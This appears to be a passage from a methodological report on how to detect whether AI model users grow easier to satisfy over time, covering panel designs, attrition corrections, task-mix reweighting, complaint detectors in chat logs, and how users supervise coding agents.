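If heavy users are more lenient, using an assistant may lower their standards, or lenient people may use assistants more. A long panel can test whether increases in use tend to come before or after increases in leniency. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is a good model for such a panel. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year about loneliness and their use of chatbots for company or personal advice. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

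People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern held. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that chatbot use has subtle effects, which show up more in changeable feelings than in a stable view of oneself. Similarly, asking people how demanding they are in general could show no change even as they accept worse answers, so a study of whether users become easier to satisfy should mainly measure how they judge specific answers.

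Researchers often analyze such data with a *cross-lagged model*, which tests both directions at once. In a drift study, *L* could be leniency, measured by ratings of reference answers, and *U* could be hours of use:

*L*ₜ = *k*₁*L*ₜ₋₁ + *k*₂*U*ₜ₋₁ + error

*U*ₜ = *k*₃*U*ₜ₋₁ + *k*₄*L*ₜ₋₁ + error

A positive *k*₂ means that heavy users later become more lenient than their earlier leniency would predict. A positive *k*₄, which can occur in the same data, means that lenient people later use the assistant more.

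But *k*₂ can be positive even if use doesn't lower standards. Suppose some people have always been easygoing and have always used the assistant a lot. A single survey measures their leniency imprecisely, so controlling for it removes only part of the difference between them and other people. Their heavy use then helps predict their later leniency even though nobody has changed. Like the false drift in the panel regression, this error comes from using a noisy measure as a control.

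A *random-intercept* version of the model removes stable differences between people by comparing each person with their own average. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to four rounds of data from 1,923 older Dutch adults, collected over about a decade. Using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness later (β = −0.07), but loneliness didn't predict later internet use. Both results differ from Folk and Dunn's, though the studies also differed in their participants, technology and time between surveys.

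Neither version of the model can rule out a cause that changes over time. A new job with tight deadlines could make someone use the assistant more in March and accept rougher answers by July, and in the model the heavier use would look like the cause. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events for a similar reason, and a drift panel should include questions about changes in workload. Results also depend on which other variables the model includes. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, feeling supported by chatbots predicted lower loneliness directly, but predicted higher loneliness through an increase in social anxiety. The study describes its results as predictive associations rather than causal effects.

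The time between surveys determines which effects a cross-lagged model can find. If two weeks of heavy use make people more lenient and the effect fades within a month, surveys four months apart will probably miss it.

### How long a panel should run

The length of a panel matters much more than the number of survey rounds for detecting a slow, steady drift. The table estimates how many users each schedule needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 points a year on a five-point scale. It assumes that each user rates three reference answers per round and is as inconsistent as the patients who rated health vignettes twice.

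| Schedule | Length | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 daily rounds | 4 days | about 1.1 million |
| 5 weekly rounds | 4 weeks | about 23,000 |
| 7 monthly rounds | 6 months | about 430 |
| 4 rounds, four months apart | 12 months | about 150 |
| 13 monthly rounds | 12 months | about 70 |

These are minimum numbers, because they assume that everyone drifts at the same rate and nobody leaves. Fewer than half of Folk and Dunn's participants completed every survey, so a year-long panel should recruit at least twice as many people as it needs. Detecting a faster drift would require far fewer users. Even so, studies lasting a few days or weeks mostly detect novelty and learning, and their results can't be extrapolated to a year of use.

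Frequent surveys can bore participants, and they can also change how participants judge the assistant. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, one participant said that the repeated questions made them notice how readily the assistant agreed with them, and they became more skeptical of it. A panel that surveys people too often could therefore prevent the drop in scrutiny it is trying to measure. Comparing participants with newcomers to the panel, as in the Italian banking survey, would help to reveal this effect, as long as the newcomers have used the assistant for a similar time.

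A reasonable plan would run for at least a year and start with people who are new to the assistant. Researchers would ask them about a few of the answers they received from it, weekly for the first month, when novelty wears off fastest, and monthly after that. Participants could also rate reference answers every three or four months, with a different set each time to limit the effect of memory. The assistant will probably change during the study. If researchers record the date of each update, they can check whether users' ratings of the reference answers shift after the assistant improves or gets worse.

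## Changes in tasks and users who leave

A panel compares people's ratings with their own earlier ones. Companies more often track one average over everyone who used the assistant that month, which can rise when the mix of tasks changes or users leave, even if no one has become easier to satisfy.

A change in the task mix alone can raise the share of answers that users accept. Suppose users accept 90% of answers to easy requests and 60% of answers to hard ones. When half of all requests are easy, they accept 75% of answers. When easy requests grow to 70% of the total, they accept 81% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60).

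Attrition can do the same. Take 100 users who make equal numbers of requests. Thirty are demanding and accept 40% of answers, while the other 70 accept 80%, so the average is 68%. If half of the demanding users leave, the average among the remaining 85 is 73%. In general, if *a* is the share of answers a user accepts and *p* is the user's probability of staying, then

average among those who stay − average among everyone = Cov(*p*, *a*)/*p̄*,

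where Cov is the covariance and *p̄* is the average probability of staying. In the example, this is 0.042/0.85, or 4.9 points. The average rises when people who accept more answers are more likely to stay. It falls when they are more likely to leave, for example because casual, easily pleased users lose interest.

User effects in a panel regression remove this error if the people who leave would have changed in the same way as those who stay. They don't help if people leave because their standards have risen, since the panel then loses the users who would have lowered the trend.

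### How much the task mix changes in practice

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. This took about a year, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which also reports that satisfaction is highest for personal or reflective matters and lower for images and technical help. If many of the added messages were personal, average satisfaction should have risen for that reason alone.

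Claude's traffic changed in a similar direction over just three months. Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (March 2026) compares samples of conversations from November 2025 and February 2026.

| Conversations on Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Ten most common tasks, as a share of all conversations | 24% | 19% |
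| Average US hourly wage for the tasks | $49.3 | $47.9 |
| Schooling needed to understand the user's prompts | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |

The mix of tasks and the mix of users changed at the same time. Students in some countries were on a break in February, which explains part of the fall in coursework. Coding was moving to Anthropic's service for developers, and many new sign-ups brought in more casual users, who asked about sports results and the weather.

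In the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a Claude model judged that 78% of conversations about everyday personal tasks succeeded, as did 61% of those about software development. If all personal conversations succeeded at the first rate and all others at the second, the November average would be 67%, which happens to match the actual figure. The shift from 35% to 42% personal conversations would then raise the average by 1.2 points, enough to mislead a company watching for a drift of a point or two.

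The mix also changes within a week. In the June 2026 edition, personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. On the same assumptions, measured success would be about 2.5 points higher on a Saturday than on a Friday. The samples from November and February both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so weekends don't explain the difference between them.

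### Why experienced Claude users appear more successful

The March report also compares users by *tenure*, the time since they signed up. Anthropic counted users who had joined at least six months earlier as high-tenure and everyone else as low-tenure. A Claude model judged whether each conversation had succeeded, through a system that kept individual transcripts from the researchers.

| What the comparison adjusts for | High-tenure users' lead in success |
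|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 percentage points |
| The specific task and type of request | about 3 points |
| The same, plus the model, language, country, and whether the use was work, coursework or personal | about 4 points |

Anthropic suggests that people may learn to get more out of Claude as they use it. Longer-term users were more likely than newer ones to work through a task with Claude in several rounds, and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work.

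Experienced users' heavier use for work makes their 5-point lead more surprising. Among people who had signed up a year earlier, 38% of conversations were personal, against 44% for the newest users. If personal conversations succeed as often as the January figures suggest, this difference should have put the experienced users about a point behind. But comparing people within narrow tasks shrank their lead from 5 points to 3, so within work and personal use they must have brought more of the tasks that tend to go well, which an adjustment for broad categories alone would have missed.

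Anthropic discusses two other explanations. One is that early adopters may always have been different, since many were programmers and other technical people. The tasks whose users had the longest average tenure included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the shortest included writing haikus and suggesting party food. Adjusting for tasks removes some of this difference, but a skilled early adopter may still write better prompts than a newcomer with the same task. The June edition uses tenure as a proxy for enthusiasm when it analyzes survey answers, because tenure separates early adopters from later ones.

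The other explanation is *survivorship*. The sample includes people who signed up a year earlier only if they still use Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 65%. If the more successful half are twice as likely to stay for six months, the remaining users will average 70%. This would produce the whole 5-point lead even if nobody had learned anything.

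There is some evidence that people leave after bad experiences. *RAW* (2026), a paper on how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, cites a finding by Li and colleagues (2020) that about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot came after a single error in which the conversation got stuck, and 90% came after three or fewer. These figures would be more informative if we also knew how many such errors the people who stayed had encountered. In Anthropic's data on its coding tool, from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people who seemed to be novices gave up on 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who often give up on sessions are probably also more likely to leave, though the two aren't the same.

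Tenure is also a rough measure of experience. Someone who signed up two years ago and returned last week counts as a high-tenure user. Because Anthropic sampled conversations rather than people, those who use Claude most have the most influence on the result.

### Users who object less may look more successful

Lower standards could produce the same lead. The measure of success is Claude's own assessment of the transcript, which includes the user's reactions. A reply like "that's wrong, try again" strongly suggests that the answer failed, but when the user moves on without objecting, Claude has to find the mistake itself. Long-time users who had stopped objecting to bad answers would then look more successful.

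Suppose 35% of conversations fail for new and experienced users alike. The judge detects 90% of failures when the user objects and 50% when they don't. If new users object to 60% of failures, the judge records a success rate of 74%. For experienced users to appear 4 points more successful, they would have to object to only about 31% of failures. That is a big drop, so with these numbers, reduced objections would more plausibly explain part of the lead than all of it. If the judge depended more on users' reactions and detected only 20% of failures without an objection, a drop from 60% to about 44% would be enough.

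Anthropic checked the judge against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and describes the measure as directionally accurate rather than exact. Users had given feedback on all of these conversations, so the check shows little about how the judge treats users who don't react. The experienced users tend to work in several rounds, which suggests that they haven't simply become passive, although a user can ask for many revisions without noticing any errors.

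Anthropic has recognized a related problem in its coding data, where verified success requires firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code, or explicit confirmation from the user. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers, and Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. A classifier for signs of failure counted users' pushback on the output as one such sign. These measures differ from the one in the March report, but they show how users' manners can affect a measure of success.

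Several tests could tell whether this affects the tenure result:

- Researchers could edit transcripts, removing an objection from some and adding one to others, and count how often the judge changes its verdict. This would show how much it relies on users' reactions.
- Experts could grade the answers of high- and low-tenure users without seeing what the user wrote next or how long they had been a customer. If the lead disappears, the answers weren't better.
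- Anthropic could repeat the comparison on coding sessions and count only passing tests and saved changes, leaving out anything the user said.
- Users of different tenure could judge the same saved answers. If experienced users accept more of the bad ones, they are easier to satisfy, although early adopters might have been that way from the start.

If expert grades confirm the lead, the measured success did not come from users objecting less. Users may still have lowered their standards, though, while also becoming better at prompting.

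### Adjusting for a different task mix

Requests with the same task label often differ in difficulty, but comparing users or dates within a task, as Anthropic did, assumes they are equally hard. Anthropic's example is "debugging", which can mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking a whole codebase. If users bring harder debugging jobs as they gain experience, a comparison within the category will make them look harder to satisfy than they are.

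*Reweighting* keeps the task mix fixed when calculating the average. In the first example, counting easy and hard requests equally at both dates gives 75% both times, so the apparent 6-point rise disappears. The choice of weights matters if acceptance has changed more for some tasks than for others. If acceptance rises 10 points for hard requests and stays the same for easy ones, the average rises 5 points with the old mix and 3 points with the new one. Both averages are correct, but for different sets of requests, so a study should also report the change for each task. Reweighting can't measure the change in acceptance for a task that appears at only one of the two dates.

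### Adjusting for people who leave

Analysts can reweight people too, by giving each user who stays a weight of one divided by the probability that someone like them would stay. In the attrition example, half of the demanding users stayed, so each of them counts twice, and the average returns to 68%. This works only if the demanding users who stayed resemble those who left. Suppose the 15 who left had accepted 30% of answers and the 15 who stayed had accepted 50%. The average after they leave is then 74.7%, and reweighting lowers it only to 71%, not to 68%.

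A *selection model* is meant to correct for such unrecorded differences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, used one in a study of well-being among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 people and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37.1%) took part again.

Their correction, named after the economist James Heckman, has two parts. One equation predicts who returns. The other predicts the outcome, and includes an extra term for unrecorded traits that affect both. Among people who return,

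expected outcome = *X*β + ρσλ, with λ = φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*).

*X*β is the ordinary prediction from a person's recorded characteristics, and *z* is their predicted tendency to return. φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on returning and those on the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the recorded characteristics don't explain.

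The term λ is large for people who returned despite a low predicted chance of returning. It is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance and 1.4 for someone with a 20% chance. If ρ is 0.3 and σ is 1, selection adds 0.06 to the first person's predicted outcome and 0.42 to the second's. In Zhang and colleagues' models of how people's chatbot use developed, the estimated ρ was between 0.29 and 0.37, so people who returned for unrecorded reasons also tended to be more engaged with chatbots than their other answers predicted.

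A selection model is most convincing when something affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. Otherwise the correction relies heavily on assuming that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. The strongest candidate in the Character.AI study was the number of tasks a person had completed successfully on Prolific, the site that recruited and paid the participants. An increase of one standard deviation in that number doubled the odds of returning. But experienced survey-takers may also use chatbots differently. A drift study could do better by offering randomly chosen participants more money to return, since the size of the offer can't be related to their earlier standards.

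People who leave a study haven't necessarily stopped using the assistant or become dissatisfied with it. About 60% of Zhang and colleagues' original participants were no longer active on Prolific, and they made up nearly all of those who didn't return to the survey. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in chatbot use. Yet among those who did return, heavier users were more likely to still be using Character.AI.

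Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned. People with lower well-being were more likely to return. By a rough calculation, that alone could account for about 0.3 points of the 0.58-point drop. Comparing the same 439 people at both dates would avoid this error, but it would not show how the other 743 changed.

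Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't eliminate bias from unrecorded factors. An alternative is to calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest results that the missing people could produce. In the attrition example, the 15 users who left could now accept anything from none to all of the assistant's answers. Stronger assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 15 who left | Average for all 100 users | Change from 68% |
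|---|---|---|
| None | 62–77% | −6 to +9 points |
| They accept no more than those who stayed | 62–73% | −6 to +5 points |
| They also accept no less than before they left | 68–73% | 0 to +5 points |

The last assumption is risky, because users may have left because they were growing dissatisfied. When many users leave, bounds that assume nothing about them become too wide to be useful. If 37.1% of a panel returned and 60% of those people had become more lenient, the share for the whole panel could be from 22% to 85%. If 90% returned, it would be between 54% and 64%.

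Following up people who leave is better than any of these corrections. Researchers can collect several ways to contact participants at the start, so that they can still reach someone whose account on a recruitment site has closed. They can also pick a random fifth of those who drop out, make a much greater effort to reach them, and count each one five times. This works well if most of that fifth respond. People who have quit the assistant can't rate its latest answers to their own questions, but they can still rate saved reference answers and say why they left. Their ratings would show whether they were more demanding than those who stayed. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up included 108 people who had stopped using the chatbot, and recorded their use as zero. That makes sense for use, but recording their satisfaction as zero would treat them as if they had rejected every answer, when they had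 no current answers to judge.

### When adjusting for tasks hides drift

Adjusting for the task mix assumes that users' standards don't affect what they ask for. But someone who has become easier to satisfy may ask for less. For example, a manager who has to understand supplier contracts might ask for clause-by-clause analyses in January and reject four in ten. By June, the manager might ask for half-page summaries and reject one in ten, even though they would have rejected the same summaries in January as too thin for the purpose.

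If many users do this, summaries could grow from 50% to 70% of requests. Users would still accept 90% of summaries and 60% of analyses, but overall acceptance would rise from 75% to 81%. A researcher who compared acceptance within each task would find no change and attribute the whole rise to the task mix. The log would look the same if managers had fewer important contracts to read, or had learned that a summary was enough.

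Users whose standards have dropped may also start handing over difficult work they used to do themselves. Suppose they now accept 95% of answers to easy requests and 70% of answers to hard ones, but easy requests have fallen to 20% of the total. Overall acceptance is still 75%, and only the comparison within tasks shows a change. That comparison also fails if the task labels don't distinguish the new, harder work from the old.

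The true drift could therefore lie outside the range between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. In Anthropic's comparison, adjusting for tasks removed about 2 of the 5 points. Those 2 points could reflect what experienced users have learned about which tasks suit Claude, or they could reflect lower standards if users have stopped bringing it problems on which they once insisted on a good answer.

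To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what the user was trying to achieve, which the request alone may not show. They could ask a sample of users to describe their purpose before typing a request, then have experts judge whether the answer served it. They could also give users the same assignment on two dates, such as deciding whether to sign a certain type of contract, and let them choose what to ask for. If users insist on a full analysis in January but settle in June for a summary that misses an important clause, the change in what they asked for is part of the drift.

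## Follow-up questions, repeated requests and corrections in chat logs

A user who spots a mistake in an answer may point it out in the next message, which the company's chat logs keep. These logs cover far more people than any panel, without a survey. If the same users complain less over several months, they may have become easier to satisfy. But people also complain less when answers improve, when they learn to write better requests, or when they decide that complaining is pointless.

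### How users react to an answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted users' messages with a scheme from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The scheme covers messages in which users rephrase a request, say that the answer is wrong, say how to correct it, ask for something it left out (which the scheme calls asking for clarification), or praise it. Many services also record *regeneration*, when a user asks for a new answer to the same request, and *abandonment*, when a user gives up on a conversation. The table lists reasons each reaction could become rarer.

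| Reaction | Better answers | Lower standards or less scrutiny | Better prompts | Users who have given up asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The first answer fits | A rough fit is good enough | The first wording is clear | They don't expect new wording to help |
| Pointing out an error | There are fewer errors | They miss errors or let them pass | They warn against common errors in advance | They expect the same error again |
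| Correcting an error | There is less to correct | They leave wrong details in | They supply the right facts at the start | They fix the answer themselves |
| Asking for clarification | Answers are complete | They don't mind gaps | They ask for the detail at the start | They look it up elsewhere |
| Regeneration | The first version is good | The first version will do | The prompt rules out bad versions | They expect every version to be similar |
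| Abandonment | They get what they need | They settle for a poor answer | They get what they need sooner | They bring only tasks they expect to work |
| Praise | Good answers no longer impress them | They pay less attention to quality | They need fewer messages, so have fewer chances to say thanks | They stop reacting to answers at all |

Lower standards would be more likely to increase praise than reduce it, but praise is also a poor guide to quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used ChatGPT's models for free in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site, where many people were testing models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make a model break its rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

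Giving up can be more sensible than complaining, because the assistant's next answer may be no better. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a scoring model to compare answers that had drawn a complaint with the same assistant's next attempt. Even when the scoring took the complaint into account, the new answer scored higher only 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. Those assistants mostly date from 2023. If newer ones respond better to complaints, users have more reason to complain, and a company could mistake the increase in complaints for a rise in users' standards.

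A follow-up can also be a sign of interest. Someone who asks for axis labels on a chart may have been unhappy with it, or may have liked it enough to put it in a report. Liu, Zhang and Choi count such a request as negative feedback, but not messages that only continue the topic or start a new one. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) instead counts refining an answer over several messages as a sign of skill. Grading the answer before the follow-up would help show which reading is right. If follow-ups become rarer after flawed answers but not after good ones, a general loss of interest is unlikely to explain the decline.

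### How well software detects complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labeled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact category. Feedback was very common under this scheme, which counts requests for more detail as feedback. In WildChat, 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message, compared with 43 of 74 in LMSYS.

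The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the same conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback (its *precision*), and it found only 36% of all the feedback (its *recall*). It chose the correct label out of six, including "no feedback", for 49% of messages. When it only had to decide whether a message contained feedback, its accuracy was lower, at 41.6%. Merging six labels into two can't lower accuracy, so the model presumably answered the two questions in separate runs and did worse on the easier one.

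Newer models may do better. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a scheme that adds requests to regenerate an answer or continue an unfinished one. Its labeling model scored 0.80 for messages without feedback and 0.78 for praise on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The other categories, including complaints, were too rare in the 90 test conversations for a reliable score, and language models played the user in 60 of those conversations. Simulated users also gave far more praise than real ones, so they are a poor substitute for real users when testing a complaint detector.

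A change of prompt can look like a change in users. The share of messages that a detector flags is

share flagged = true share × recall / precision.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested an earlier prompt on the same messages, which had a recall of 27.0% and a precision of 76.0%. If half of all follow-ups contain feedback, the earlier prompt would flag 18% of follow-ups and the newer one 29%. A company that switched from the newer prompt to the earlier one would therefore record about 40% less feedback from the same messages.

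Keeping the detector fixed doesn't solve the problem if users change how they write. Suppose a fifth of follow-ups correct an error, both in a user's first month and in the sixth, and the detector catches 60% of blunt corrections ("That's wrong, it's Canberra") but only 30% of terse ones ("Canberra?"). If users become terser over time, the measured correction rate will fall even though the true rate hasn't changed.

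| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups that correct an error | 20% | 20% |
| Corrections that are blunt | 80% | 40% |
| Corrections that the detector catches | 54% | 42% |
| Other follow-ups that it wrongly flags | 5% | 5% |
| Follow-ups flagged as corrections | 14.8% | 12.4% |

Flagged corrections fall by about a sixth, although users correct the assistant exactly as often as before. An analyst who knows the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f* can recover the true share:

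true share = (share flagged − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

This gives 20% in both months. But if the analyst reuses the month 1 recall for month 6, the estimate for month 6 is 15%, and the false decline grows from 2.4 points to 5. People therefore have to label a random sample from each period, as with the LLM judges that grade answers.

### OpenAI's measure of interaction quality

Chatterji and colleagues estimated ChatGPT users' satisfaction from their next messages. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a classifier labeled each interaction good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio of good to bad was above 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia.

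Better answers could explain this rise, and ChatGPT's models improved during the period. But the ratio of good to bad interactions could also have risen from 3 to 4 with no change in the answers. This would have happened if a quarter of the users with bad interactions had stopped complaining and moved on, so that the classifier labeled their interactions unknown.

The mix of topics changed too. Study co-author David Deming reports in the newsletter forklightning that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. That drop would raise the overall ratio, while the growth in multimedia requests would lower it.

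The labels are doubtful. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human labelers' agreement with each other on interaction quality had a kappa of 0.13, barely better than chance, according to a critique of the study's methods. Random mistakes average out over a million messages, but a bias toward reading silence or brief replies as contentment would not. A passage quoted in National Review offers some support for the classifier, because requests for information or advice scored higher than other requests both on this measure and in users' direct feedback. However, both measure users' reactions, not whether the answers were correct.

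### Users who adapt to the assistant

People adapted to the limits of voice assistants before chatbots became popular. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied 2021 and 2022 logs from a smartphone voice assistant. Human reviewers judged one response to each of about 14,000 sampled users as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers then compared users with similar devices, requests and earlier activity. Those who received an unhelpful response were up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again about a day later. The difference was no longer significant after about a week.

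The researchers also followed 5,000 users for six months and measured how unusual the wording of their requests was. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, for example, while a request for the barometric pressure scored 27.1. New users' requests scored 30% higher than existing users' requests in the first month, then gradually converged with them. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to an unusual request, so this convergence would have made failures rarer even if the assistant never improved.

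According to Xiu and colleagues, the convergence happened because some users with unusual requests left and others adapted or, as the paper puts it, "gave in". Users who soon left had an average score of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The score rises for both complicated phrasing and rare topics, so it can't show whether the users who adapted had lowered their standards. Someone who learns to say "Will it rain today?" instead of a long sentence still gets the forecast they wanted, but someone who stops asking about barometric pressure gets less than they wanted.

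The paper also estimates how much attrition inflates satisfaction in surveys of active users. In its example, a true satisfaction rate of 60% appears as 68%, assuming dissatisfied users are 30 points less likely to return. If the gap were 3.2 points, the same formula would give an error of less than one point. One bad response is a smaller setback than being dissatisfied in general, so the real error could lie anywhere between these two.

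Chatbot users also settle into habits quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first message of each session and separated the task from the phrasing around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". They then measured how much each message differed from the user's earlier ones, using software that represents texts as points in space.

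Users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three sessions. But within about five sessions they settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests, and later added few others. These habits varied between people and didn't converge on a single best style. Among longer-term users, those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The link remained strong in a model that allowed for stable differences between users, such as some people being more polite.

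This matters for drift because rephrasing and corrections may also decline in the first few sessions while people find a style that works. A study that starts on a user's first day should analyze that period separately. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people stop experimenting because a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any prompt, so users who get an "okay" answer have no sign that more effort would produce a better one. That could keep standards low, but researchers can't tell from first messages alone whether users objected to the answers.

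A new model seems to disrupt these habits. The WildChat site added GPT-4 about six months after GPT-3.5, and 246 users had more than three sessions with each. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their last requests to GPT-3.5 by about as much as newcomers' early requests differ from each other. But the users chose when to switch, and some may have done so because they wanted to try something new. Comparing them with people who stayed with GPT-3.5 over the same weeks would show how much phrasing changes without a new model. A new model's release could also help a drift study. If users complain less because they have given up on an assistant, some of them should try again with the new model, and complaints about errors should rise for a while.

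### Less checking of finished work

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* measures user behavior that a chat log can show, such as clarifying a goal or questioning an answer. It covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an *artifact*, a finished product such as a document, app or piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations but questioned the results less.

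| Behavior | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |

These figures compare different conversations in the same week, so they can't show that anyone became less critical over time. A person might question a legal argument in the morning and accept a web page in the afternoon without having changed their standards.

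Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further checking, but also notes that factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a page, and that users may check artifacts outside the chat. A programmer who runs the code tests it more thoroughly than one who asks Claude to explain it, but the chat log would show only the request for an explanation. Combining chat logs with records of test runs or later edits would capture some of these outside checks.

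Anthropic's sample also limits what the index can detect. It included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who took the first answer and left. Those people may have been satisfied or may have stopped checking, and a study of drift needs to include them. Longer conversations also give users more chances to question something, which may partly explain why questioning was 5.6 times as likely in conversations where users refined the work as in those where they didn't.

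Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones. This would still compare different people, and the experienced group may differ because it includes more early adopters and leaves out people who stopped using the assistant. Anthropic's finding that long-time users are more successful has the same problems. Following the same accounts for a year would avoid most of them.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

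Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write files and run commands for the user, so their logs show how users supervise them as well as what users complain about. A user can approve each action in advance or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's study, republished by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

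Experienced users seem to have become careless if we look only at approvals, but more careful if we look only at interruptions. Anthropic's own summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes them as intervening "only when needed". That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many were needed.

The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per action. In separate Anthropic data on expertise, Claude took about 5 actions per prompt in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. Experience is not the same as expertise, but if those figures also held for new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action.

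Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many actions should have been rejected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But if 98% of the requested commands were safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 98% of requests. Approvals are also hard to compare before and after the default changed, because a user may have stopped reviewing commands only because of the new setting.

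Requests for repairs are similarly hard to interpret. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude may have been writing fewer bugs, or users may have been noticing fewer. The share could also have fallen without any drop in the number of repairs, because people were using Claude Code more for other work, such as running software and writing documents. Comparing how often experts and novices correct Claude wouldn't help, because Anthropic's classifier uses those corrections to identify experts.

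### Following reactions to known errors

The strongest use of logs would be to find errors by auditing answers, then see how the same users react to equally serious errors over time. Auditors would examine a random sample of answers without seeing what the user wrote next. For each error, they would record how much harm it could do. Someone else would then read the next few messages and record whether the user objected. Here is what this could show for one group of users:

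| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a serious error | 20% | 12% |
| Errors to which users object | 40% | 30% |
| Objections per 100 answers | 8 | 3.6 |

Objections fall by 4.4 per 100 answers. If users had kept objecting to 40% of errors, there would have been 4.8 objections in month 12, so better answers account for 3.2 of the 4.4. The other 1.2 come from users objecting to a smaller share of errors. Without an audit, a log of complaints would show only the total drop, not how much of it came from each cause.

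Errors of equal severity aren't always equally easy to notice. As assistants improve, they may stop making obvious mistakes and leave mainly subtle ones, which users would miss even if they read as carefully as before. Researchers could shuffle old and new errors together, show the answers to people who haven't used the assistant, and count how many notice each error. An analysis that follows each user could then estimate

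log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α*ᵢ* + γ*t* + δ × severity + θ × ease of noticing,

where *p* is the probability that user *i* objects to an error at time *t*, and α*ᵢ* is the user's own baseline, as in the panel regression. A negative γ means that the same users have become less likely to object to comparable errors. Researchers should also compare errors within the same kind of task, since a wrong date matters less in a birthday poem than in a contract.

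This design needs few enough reactions that people can label them by hand instead of relying on the weak automatic detectors. Detecting a drop in objections from 40% to 30% with 80% probability takes about 360 errors in each period. Finding those errors takes more work than labeling the reactions, because at the error rates in the table, auditors would have to check about 1,800 answers from month 1 and 3,000 from month 12, or more if a few users account for many of the errors.

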